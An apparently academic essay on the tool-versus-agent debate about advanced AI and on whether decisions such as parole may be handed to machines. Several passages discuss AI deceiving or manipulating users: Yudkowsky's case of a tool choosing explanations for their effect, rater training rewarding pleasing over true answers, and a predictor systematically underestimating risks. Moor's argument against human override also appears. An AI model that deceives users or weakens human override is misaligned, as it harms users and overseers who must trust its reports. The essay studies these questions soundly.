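By 2012 the argument had moved to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems at least as capable as people at almost everything. The Singularity Institute was a research group worried about such systems, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised it for assuming that an AGI would have to be an agent. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

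Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can use or ignore. It has no reason to trick anybody, because it is not trying to bring anything about. He thinks tools and agents can share a first step, which is to calculate, from a set of data D, the action A that would maximise some quantity P. They differ in the second:

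- Tool: find the A that maximises P, then explain A to the user.
- Agent: find the A that maximises P, then carry out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky believed they could do this with most existing software, and that a tool AGI would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. One objection was that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could recommend what data to collect and leave the collecting to people. Another objection was that developers would build agents anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky thought anyone so reckless would probably ignore theories of safe agents too, so the remedy was security to stop them.

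Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that "explain A to the user" hides a lot of difficulty. A very capable system could explain its plan in many ways, and something has to select one. If the system selects the explanation that leads to the outcome it scores highest, it may tell the user something false that gets them to bring that outcome about. Selecting for accuracy can also go wrong. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and helps make the prediction accurate.

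Yudkowsky adds that people often could not check the explanation anyway. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a doctor may have to trust the proposal without being able to check it. He also disputes Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without asking for approval. Programmers build in human approval when it is worth the time and effort, which it often isn't.

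Yudkowsky's argument about explanations applies to systems that choose explanations based on their effect on the user. A map that always displays routes in the same format does not do that, and Karnofsky could reasonably say he meant this kind of tool. But a fixed format may not be enough to explain a cancer treatment.

Current systems support parts of both positions. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate advice from action. A language model produces text, and other software must turn that text into a deleted file or a sent email, so the same model can answer questions in a chat window and edit code in an agent. But he expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, and companies now compete to sell systems that carry out tasks themselves. He also described a tool as listing scored options for the user to inspect, which language models don't do.

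Yudkowsky's concern about explanations fits the way developers train chatbots. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that current general-purpose systems learn mainly by predicting how texts continue and by giving answers that human raters like. The second method rewards an answer for its effect on a person, and a pleasing answer may not be true. Still, many people get useful explanations from chatbots every day, and when a program can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof, nobody has to take it on trust.

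### Whether tools stay tools

Branwen argues that tools would tend to turn into agents even if they were safe, first because human involvement limits speed. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, improving everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed while they remain involved. In a more extreme case, suppose Marta's drafting system takes one minute to prepare an application and she takes 59 minutes to approve it. Making the software ten times as fast would save 54 seconds, whereas letting it send the application without her would save 59 minutes, which could matter if the landlord accepts the first good offer.

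The second step is that the person contributes less as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

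Third, Branwen argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system can learn to pick things up with a robot arm by trying a movement, seeing the result and trying a better one. It could hardly learn this by only studying a collection of random movements, which would contain almost no successful grips. The Go program AlphaGo reached about professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became better than any person by playing against itself. Systems can also learn faster by choosing which examples to study or how long to spend on a hard problem, and Branwen counts these choices as actions.

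Finally, an agent can do whatever a tool can by giving advice and taking no other action. Given enough experience to learn when to only advise, it should never do worse than the tool, and will sometimes do better. So Branwen expects people who use agents to outcompete people who use tools. Regulation and fear of disasters may slow the change, but the competitive pressure to use agents will remain.

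The first two steps are persuasive wherever speed matters and mistakes are minor or rare. The third is weaker than it appears. A program that learned Go by playing millions of games can still be used only to suggest moves, so the benefits of learning by acting don't show that the finished system should act for its user. The last step compares what tools and agents can achieve but leaves out the harm their errors do. An agent that finds Marta a better flat nine times out of ten but signs a terrible lease the tenth time may be worse for her than a website.

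Developers have largely moved in the direction Branwen predicted, giving language models access to browsers and code and using reinforcement learning to make them better at long tasks. Bengio and colleagues likewise think that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. But language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting text, which is surprising if intelligence depends on acting. Branwen later complicated this by noting that GPT-3, an early language model trained this way, was good at imitating agents. Approval steps also remain. In Epoch's tests, the leading models still needed a person to revise their open-ended work, so removing that person would save time but lower quality.

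Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a different conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would help develop new services. Together they could do almost anything, though no single system would pursue a broad goal over a long period. For Marta, one service would search listings, another would estimate a fair rent and a third would check the lease, and she would decide what to do with the results.

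Drexler was wrong, or at least early, about specialisation, since one general model can now do all three jobs. His picture better fits how many firms use that model, running it in separate sessions with limited permissions so that one copy writes a piece of code and another reviews it. But a system made of bounded services can still be unbounded. If a short program passes the best listing to the lease checker, and then passes any acceptable lease on for signature, Marta has the negotiating system again, even though each part does only a small job.

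### Proposals to limit agency

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, accept many kinds of agent but want developers to stop short of full autonomy. They divide systems into five levels by how much of a program the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
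4. The model decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They then consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness. The effects on helpfulness and efficiency are mixed, because a more autonomous system can do more for its user but can also make more mistakes. Risks to safety, privacy and security increase. For example, an agent with access to someone's bank account can do their shopping, but it can also empty the account. Developers control what code the agent can use at the first four levels, but at the fifth it can create ways of causing harm that they did not foresee.

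Mitchell and colleagues also recall a 1980 incident in which US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident supports keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but is less relevant to a system that books restaurants. Supporters of AGI argue that it could help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over an AGI too, and that they see no clear benefit in full autonomy.

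It is unclear which systems their proposal would ban. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but the fifth level in their table mentions only creating and running code. Ordinary coding agents routinely do that, usually within limits someone has set. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of definitions and scales, nevertheless reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Both can be correct, since the table describes what the software can do and the 2026 report concerns whether anyone still oversees it. A ban would have to specify whether it applies to all software with that ability or only to software running without oversight.

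Bengio and colleagues would go further and build a powerful system that is not an agent. They think dangerous agency needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very little ability to affect the world and no goals. One part would generate theories that explain observations. The other would take a question X and a possible answer Y and give the probability that Y is true, written P(Y | X).

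This differs from Karnofsky's tool, which looks for the best action and then has to present it. In principle, a question put to the Scientist AI has only one correct probability, given its theories and data, so it has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the listener. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection. In practice, a computer could only approximate that probability, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as an important research problem.

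They hope such a system could speed up science and also check the actions of ordinary agents. Before Marta's negotiating system signed a lease, for instance, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the listing was fraudulent. If the estimate was 3% and Marta had set a limit of 1%, the lease would not be signed. People would still have to choose the limit and decide which harms to ask about.

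Two later papers develop the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor used as a check could do serious harm only by underestimating risks in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare at the start of training and that nothing in training directly rewards them. *AI Safety* (2026) combines the predictor with independent verification and controls on what an agent can do, so that safety does not depend on the predictor alone.

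Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent. That person would ask it what to do to achieve some goal, do it, report what happened and ask again. The 2026 proof does not rule this out, because it covers goals that arise inside the predictor, not what people build around it. A safer design also does not remove the commercial pressure that Branwen describes. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can do that, and hope coordination will be easier if countries can get many of the benefits of AI without building agents.

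### Scales of autonomy

Other researchers try to measure how much of an agent a system is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to affect the surroundings, and depends partly on whether they are simulated or physical. Goal complexity is how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rate four systems, including Waymo's self-driving car.

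| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These models are old and the ratings are judgements, but they show that autonomy alone doesn't describe a system fully. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same score for autonomy, although AlphaGo could affect only a Go board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also contrast a financial adviser program that recommends trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. The two might use the same model and give the same advice. A system's profile therefore changes when someone connects it to new tools or puts it in a new setting, even without retraining.

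Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a simpler scale based on what is left for the user to do. They imagine the same model, with the same tools, answering a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request.
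2. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and sources but no longer edits its work directly.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, say, or consent to an important step.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of the work or switch the agent off, and can do nothing else.

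In this example, the developers choose how much to leave to the user, while the model's ability stays the same. A simple agent can run unattended for months while a very capable one asks before every step. Feng and colleagues place Microsoft's Copilot at level 1 of their scale and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, at level 2. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the scale to sort companies' own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

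Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level by first running it with no help, then gradually adding user involvement until it succeeds at a task. This test would have trouble separating design from ability. An agent that stops because its developers require approval and one that stops because it is stuck would both fail the first round. An evaluator would need to check why the agent stopped.

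They also propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. This makes sense if the level depends on those as well as on the agent itself, since access to a database can make a harmless assistant risky.

### Kind, degree or use

For a single choice, the line between a tool and an agent is fairly sharp. Either Marta had a chance to reject the flat before the lease became binding, or she didn't. A whole system makes many choices, which vary in importance and in how much discretion it has, so it can be an agent to a greater or lesser degree. The negotiating system is more of an agent if it can also pick the neighbourhood than if it can only haggle over the rent.

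How much of an agent a language model is depends largely on how people use it. The same model could power all five of Marta's systems, which would differ in the permissions she gave it and the instructions it ran on. Asking whether a language model is a tool or an agent therefore makes little sense without knowing what someone has connected it to.

Whether a system has goals of its own is a separate question, and the difference may be one of kind. A standing order acts every month but has no goals. A chatbot that can't act might still have learned in training to steer the people who talk to it. Yudkowsky and Bengio are mainly concerned with such goals, because they affect whether anyone can trust a system's advice. Marta needs to know about them too, but even perfectly honest software could sign a lease that she would have refused.

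Whether the drafting system is a tool or an agent depends as much on Marta's habits as on its permissions. Feng and colleagues observe that if an agent can earn money once a user clicks "approve", it is about as risky as one that needs no click. Suppose Marta gets twelve draft applications a day and approves each within two seconds. An inspector who looked only at the system's permissions would class it as a tool, even though it is in effect choosing where she applies to live.

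## Whether some decisions should never be given to a machine

Marta could stop her software from choosing where she lives by taking away its power to sign leases. Some critics argue that nobody should hand certain decisions to a machine, however well it makes them. If they are right, good test results would not justify automating those decisions.

We can compare their arguments using an invented example. In one country, judges decide which prisoners get parole, meaning early release under supervision. The government is considering a computer system that would decide instead, and experts agree that it is more accurate. Of every 1,000 applicants, 400 would commit another crime if released and 600 would not.

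| What happens to the 1,000 prisoners | Judges decide | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Go free and stay out of trouble | 420 | 510 |
| Go free and reoffend | 120 | 60 |
| Stay in prison but would have stayed out of trouble | 180 | 90 |
| Stay in prison and would have reoffended | 280 | 340 |

The judges make 300 mistakes and the system makes 150, with fewer of each kind. Anyone who wants to keep the judges has to explain what would justify the extra 150 mistakes.

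### Weizenbaum's argument

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who lets the patient do most of the talking. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the program responded with a question about why. Weizenbaum considered it a gimmick, but according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

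The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby saw a serious use for it. He had worked at a large state hospital where, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month, and he thought a program might help them. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes how his own project, called Doctor, moved into the artificial intelligence laboratory that John McCarthy was setting up at Stanford.

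Weizenbaum was appalled. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) ranges widely, but its argument against such uses goes roughly like this:

1. Deciding is calculation, so in principle someone can program it. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotions and other things that nobody can calculate.
2. A computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence is alien to some human concerns.
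3. Judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient involves those concerns and calls for choosing.
4. A computer would therefore do these tasks on a basis that nobody should accept, even when its answers were correct.
5. So people ought not to give computers these tasks.

Just Tech's summary of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* treats the distinction between deciding and choosing as crucial to the book. Weizenbaum uses "deciding" more narrowly than Moor, whose sense of the word includes evaluating the alternatives. Moor would say that a checkers program chooses its moves, while Weizenbaum would say that it calculates them.

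The second step applies even to very intelligent computers. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeats a statement from his book that he sees no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argues that it would still be an outsider to part of human life, because it would not have grown up as a person does. Many tasks don't require understanding that part of life. In a passage that appears in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he calls it appropriate to let an automatic pilot keep an aeroplane on a predetermined course.

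Weizenbaum accepts that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions and might sometimes get them right. He objects, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He also makes a milder argument, quoted in The New Republic, that people should not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. The stricter argument holds only if the gap between computers and people is permanent, while the milder one would no longer apply if someone found a way to make computers wise.

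Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thought Weizenbaum had a good point but had put it badly. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Kuipers agrees that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from an intelligent computer, and that judges and psychiatrists need to share a culture with the people they deal with. But he considers this a technical reason against using a computer rather than a moral one. The difference matters for parole because a technical objection implies that the machine will do the job badly, and the table suggests that this machine does it well.

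Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on MYCIN, the program that recommended antibiotics, found a further premise in the book, that it is wrong to treat anyone as less than a whole person. In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) objects that it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. An election official who gave extra weight to the ballots of people who had suffered more would wrong everyone else. Similarly, a judge who considers the whole prisoner also considers his accent and tattoos, and may be harsher because of them.

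Even so, parole involves more than predicting crime. A judge may also ask whether the prisoner has faced up to what he did, or whether six years is enough punishment for it. Weizenbaum's third step is more convincing for these questions than for the prediction.

### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy reviewed the book harshly. By Weizenbaum's account, he saw no reason to object to machine psychotherapy if it "cured" people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that damages the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders but greatly harms both the patient and the surgeon.

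Weizenbaum feared that treatment by computer would lead patients to see themselves as objects. He thought this happened to many surgeons, who have to keep some psychological distance in order to cut into living flesh and, after many years, come to see everyone as an object, including themselves. Patients, he thought, should never be "forced, or even merely encouraged," to regard themselves as mere objects. He also thought that this image of what it means to be human would greatly damage the wider culture.

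In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy disputes the use of "cure", saying that lobotomy doesn't cure someone if it destroys essential parts of their personality. On this view, damage to a patient's self-image is a side effect that researchers can look for in trials, as they would with a drug. McCarthy asks Weizenbaum whether trying to build a computer psychiatrist would still be immoral if its developers took medicine's usual precautions. He does not support any existing program, and considers work on a computer psychiatrist premature until scientists understand mental processes better.

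McCarthy also denied that computers had to be alien. He pointed out that people who are deaf and blind can develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's, despite experiencing it very differently. This shows that people can develop such a view without much of ordinary experience, but deaf and blind people still have human bodies and usually grow up among people who love them, so they share much more with other people than a computer does. Today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, are closer to human culture than anything Weizenbaum had seen in 1976. Weizenbaum was still making a version of his argument shortly before he died in 2008. The New Republic reports that he told a panel at Davos that an artificial companion "was never a child" and has no history.

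McCarthy has the stronger argument about patients, because Weizenbaum's claim that computer therapy necessarily makes people see themselves as objects is a prediction that could prove false. The New Republic mentions a post by OpenAI's head of safety, who felt "heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT about stress. She is only one person, and she has a professional interest in the product, but her reaction is the opposite of the one Weizenbaum feared. McCarthy's trials would miss the damage to culture, which would be much harder to test for because it might take decades and there would be no unaffected society to compare with.

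The same disagreement arises over parole. A prisoner who learns that his risk score is 41% might come to see himself as just a number, but so might a prisoner whose hearing lasted six minutes. The government could interview prisoners after both kinds of decision to find out how often each has this effect.

### Moor's informed outsider

Moor replies to Weizenbaum that lacking information is different from lacking competence. Outsiders often misjudge another culture because they know too little about it, but an informed outsider may do better than the insiders. A visiting physician, for example, may be more competent to treat a community's diseases than anyone who lives there. A computer may likewise be very good at deciding how to treat a bacterial infection, even though it has never had one.

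Moor therefore treats how good a computer is at a task as an empirical question, and the answer can vary even within one subject. The program DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. It was an expert on certain families of molecules but a novice or worse in most of chemistry, which nobody could have learned by reasoning about whether chemistry is alien to computers.

Moor also finds the word "bases" ambiguous. It could mean the computer's inner workings or the reasons it can offer for a decision, and he thinks Weizenbaum has not shown that either must always be unacceptable. Moor sees no contradiction in a computer judge supporting its decisions with detailed precedents or even "a superb philosophical theory of justice", though he doesn't predict that this will happen.

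An infection is a convenient example for him because the bacteria are the same whether or not the doctor has ever been ill. Grief or remorse may be harder to understand for someone who has never felt it. Good-sounding reasons are also easier to produce than they were in 1979. MYCIN's explanations cited the rules it had actually used, whereas a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, including a bad one, so its justification is weaker evidence that the decision was good.

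Moor's approach would require the parole system to be rigorously tested, because he thinks "the computer says so" should carry no weight otherwise. He imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of employees have the least seniority. A minister might similarly tell the public that a computer decides who stays in prison, when it only estimates each prisoner's risk and the minister chose the cut-off.

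The experts' agreement also needs a closer look, because only half of the record is clear in Moor's terms. They can count how many released prisoners reoffend. The other half is fuzzy, because nobody can observe what the 430 prisoners the system keeps inside would have done if freed. The figure of 90 wrongly held is therefore an estimate, based on similar prisoners whom judges did release. If the judges saw something in those prisoners that the records leave out, the comparison could make the system look better than it is.

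### Three dubious maxims

Even if a computer can be competent, there may be reasons to withhold power from it. Moor considers three general rules and gives a counterexample to each.

The first is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. People value the freedom to run their own lives, and a computer that decided which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion even if it chose well. But suppose people wanted to make certain medical decisions that a computer could make far better. If leaving those decisions to the computer saved many lives and prevented much suffering, Moor thinks there would be a powerful moral argument for doing so. In the parole example, the judges may want to keep their job, but that matters little compared with the 90 additional people who would go free and stay out of trouble.

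His second rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. This sounds right for life-or-death medical decisions, but some work, such as certain factory jobs or prolonged space travel, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it may be better to spare people from it by using a somewhat less competent computer. Conitzer's health hotline is a similar case, except that the worse service saves money. Neither example supports automating parole with a system less accurate than the judges, because its mistakes would harm the prisoners, while the judges would be the ones spared the work.

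Moor finds the third rule the most reasonable: computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But he imagines a counterexample in which car accidents kill tens of thousands of people, injure hundreds of thousands and cause millions of dollars in property damage when people drive. When computers drive, all these figures fall substantially, but the accident rate soars whenever passengers override the computer. Moor concludes that there is a persuasive case for preventing passengers from overriding it.

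The example works because Moor stipulates that overriding makes things worse. It also concerns only one kind of override, a passenger grabbing the controls in traffic. The passenger might still have a button that brings the car to a safe stop, and the public would want to be able to take a faulty model off the road. Someone could accept Moor's conclusion about passengers and still insist that people must always be able to withdraw the whole system.

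Suppose the judges could overrule the parole system's refusals, and did so 100 times. If only 30 of those prisoners stayed out of trouble and the other 70 reoffended, Moor would have reason to remove the judges' power to overrule. But a prisoner whose file contains another man's conviction needs somebody who can correct it, and allowing corrections would make the system more accurate. A sensible rule would separate the power to correct facts from the power to replace the system's estimate with a judge's hunch.

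### Goals and values

Instead of following the maxims, Moor argues, people should ask in each situation whether a computer would serve their goals and values better than a person would. But he thinks computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. Basic values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. By definition, there is nothing more basic to judge them by, so nobody could check whether a computer had improved them. A computer with this power might promote the welfare of computers at people's expense, or treat inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning.

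Moor thinks the prohibition leaves computers plenty to do, since people rarely change their basic values. Because the computers he has in mind are not persons and cannot be sued, he thinks people have a continuing duty to ask what a system is competent to do and why it is better than a person in a given role. He worries that economic incentives will discourage them from asking. Weizenbaum had a related fear. In a line from 1972 that appears in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which would leave people with no basis for challenging it.

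The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that the prohibition on letting computers choose values is impossible to follow, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making.

The parole system illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it estimates the probability p that a prisoner will reoffend. To turn this into a decision, it needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is. Let R be the harm of releasing someone who reoffends, and H the harm of holding someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The expected harm of releasing the prisoner is pR, and the expected harm of holding him is (1 − p)H. Releasing him is better when

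p < H / (H + R)

If wrongly releasing a prisoner is as bad as wrongly keeping one in prison, the system should release anyone whose risk is below 50%. If a wrong release is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 20%. A prisoner with a 30% risk is released under the first policy and stays in prison under the second, though the system's estimate is the same.

Moor has a good reply for this formula. Parliament can debate how to weigh H against R and give the system the answer, so people still choose the values that the computer applies. Other value choices are harder to isolate, such as whether "reoffending" means a conviction or just an arrest. If the system learns from arrests, and police stop people more often in one part of a city, its forecasts partly measure where the police go. An engineer may settle the definition by using whichever data set is easier to get, without thinking of it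 as a moral choice.

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), by the philosopher Christine Susienka, discusses COMPAS, a real system of this kind that some US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Susienka reports that its false alarms fell disproportionately on black people, while it more often underestimated the risk from white people. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms, and she notes that much depends on the definition of fairness. She adds that a bank may design its credit model to avoid bad loans rather than to be accurate, and so turn away many people who would have repaid.

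People made the value choices in all these cases, even if carelessly. Johnson's objection therefore weakens the claim that Moor's line is easy to draw more than it weakens the principle behind it. If the prohibition covered every choice that involves values, it would rule out the parole system, the credit model and probably MYCIN. A narrower reading would require people to identify the important value choices and make them openly. That seems workable for deciding how much weight to give a wrongful release, but people are unlikely to find every important value choice in a large system.

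### Bearing the moral weight

Most objections to machine judges would weaken as the machines improved. Susienka looks for an objection that would remain. She thinks something would still be missing even if the machine consistently reached the same conclusions as human experts.

Susienka's argument starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. Judges and doctors also have duties to particular people because of their role. When they make a decision that will change someone's life, she argues, respect requires them to bear its moral weight. They have to understand what the decision means for that person, endorse it as their own judgement, and tell the person. An AI system cannot do this, in her view, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability.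 Someone who merely reports the system's output does not bear that weight either.

A prisoner might be refused parole in either of two ways. In one, he gets a letter saying that his risk is 41% and he can apply again in two years. In the other, a judge who has read his file sits across from him and tells him that she is refusing parole and why. She knows that his daughter will have left school before he can apply again, and she finds it hard to tell him. He spends the same two years in prison either way, but many people would feel that the judge had given him something he was owed. That feeling is different from wanting someone to blame for a mistake, because both refusals could be correct.

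Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She goes too far when she adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A doctor who knows that a drug helps nine patients in ten has a good reason to give it to the next one. Judges also generalise, from the prisoners they remember, and may do it less reliably than a computer. But a judge can consider something nobody thought to record, such as the months a prisoner spent looking after a dying cellmate.

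Susienka's second argument concerns the people who give up the decision. If judges no longer apply the law to the person in front of them, they have fewer occasions to ask whether the law is right. Suppose the rules count against prisoners who have no address to go to. A judge who has to refuse an old man for this reason, for the tenth time that year, may start to press for a change. Susienka fears that citizens who hand over enough such decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society. On the other hand, a judge who sees only her own cases might never notice the pattern, while an auditor with access to the system's records could find all the homeless prisoners in an afternoon, provided somebody cared enough to look.

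One compromise is for the system to recommend a decision and a judge to endorse it. Susienka doubts that this would be enough, because judges would be under pressure to agree with the system. She quotes a Council of Europe report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that people in this position may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. How often people overrule machines is an empirical question, but the compromise also has a problem in principle. If a judge knows that the system makes half as many mistakes as she does, she usually has good reason to defer to it, as a doctor defers to a blood test. She can then sincerely endorse its decision only by endorsing the system.

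Susienka seems right that a refusal by letter lacks a valuable kind of recognition, but it is less clear that this recognition outweighs accuracy. Real judges vary, and one with thirty cases to hear before five o'clock may bear very little of the moral weight of her decisions. Susienka could answer that such a judge is capable of bearing it and is failing in her duty, whereas a machine could never bear it. But a prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble, and whom the judge wrongly refuses, loses years of his life, and it would be strange to tell him that respecting him required this.

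### Acting for moral reasons

Other philosophers doubt that a machine can make a moral judgement at all. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this argument about autonomous weapons in 2015. In a passage that Susienka quotes, they say that moral judgement requires at least one of four abilities. These are reaching "wide reflective equilibrium" (adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about particular cases until they fit together), perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, and having moral experiences that feel a certain way. They claim that robots cannot in principle have any of these abilities.

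On this view, the parole system could release the right people, but never for the right reasons. It releases a man because his score is below the cut-off, not because freedom matters to him. Robert Sparrow, in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), adds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A judge who tells a prisoner that he must live with what he did has had to live with things she has done. The same advice from a computer would sound hollow, even if it were good.

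People care about reasons as well as results. If a judge released a deserving prisoner because she wanted to get to lunch, everyone would object to the judge, even though the prisoner would have no complaint about the result. Part of what is wrong is that lunch has nothing to do with parole, so she would have got the next case wrong. The parole system's score does depend on something relevant, although the system has no reasons of its own. Its designers and the legislators who approved it can have moral reasons, and they can explain them to the prisoner.

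The claim that machines could never qualify is also hard to establish. A language model can already compare a principle with a set of cases and propose a revision to either. Purves and his co-authors could say that this only imitates reflection, but then they need a test that distinguishes the two. The requirement of moral experience is easier to defend, since it depends on whether machines have experiences, and nobody knows how to settle that from what they write. If their argument succeeds, it shows that the machine isn't a moral judge. They would still need to show that only a moral judge may decide whether to release a prisoner, and that seems doubtful for the forecasting part of the decision.

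### A right to a human decision

Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those concerning liberty, health and close relationships, but not for a general ban on machine decisions. She means a moral right, distinct from the limited rights to human review that some laws provide. She thinks the public should work out the limits of this right together, because doing so exercises the responsibility she wants people to keep.

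She names two earlier writers on such a right. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), emphasises that the procedure behind a decision can matter as well as the outcome. That supports Susienka's view that two identical refusals can differ morally. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), however, the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines several possible justifications for the right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none of them supports it in general. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system whose estimates match what happens. For example, about 30 in every 100 prisoners it gives a 30% risk of reoffending would go on to reoffend.

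The two rights would protect the prisoner against different things. Huq's would let him challenge a system that overestimated the risk for people like him, and a court could check his claim against the records, but it would not give him a chance to talk to anyone. Susienka's would put him in front of a judge, though the judge might be tired or prejudiced.

A right also differs from a prohibition because its holder can usually waive it. Weizenbaum would forbid the parole system whatever the prisoners thought of it. Susienka accepts that some people might prefer an AI judge, for example because their country's courts have a history of treating people like them unfairly. She does not want to stop them, but she would see their preference as a sign that the courts need reform.

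### What the prisoner would choose

Whether a prisoner should prefer the system depends on what he knows about himself. If he is confident that he will stay out of trouble, he belongs to the group of 600. Judges release 70% of that group and the system releases 85%, so he has good reason to choose the system. If he already has a burglary planned, he belongs to the group of 400. Judges release 30% of them and the system only 15%, so he should ask for a judge. A prisoner who doesn't know which group he is in has a 54% chance of release with the judges and a 57% chance with the system, and might reasonably give up three percentage points to have a person hear him out.

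This is a problem for anyone who wants to let prisoners choose. If most of the confident prisoners choose the system, judges will see a larger share of people who expect to reoffend. Once judges realise this, they will become stricter, and more prisoners will switch to the system. Asking for a human judge could then count against a prisoner who wanted one for Susienka's reasons. The government could reduce the effect by not telling judges that the prisoner had a choice, though they would probably find out.

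A prisoner's choice would still carry some weight. If he understands both options and picks the system, it is hard to argue that judges must decide for the sake of his dignity. His choice answers Susienka's first argument better than her second, because he cannot speak for the judges and citizens who lose something when they stop making such decisions. The choice also affects crime victims, who have no say in it. The judges release 120 people who go on to commit crimes, and the system releases 60. The victims of those crimes would have reason to object if prisoners could insist on a judge.

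## Which tasks workers and the public want automated

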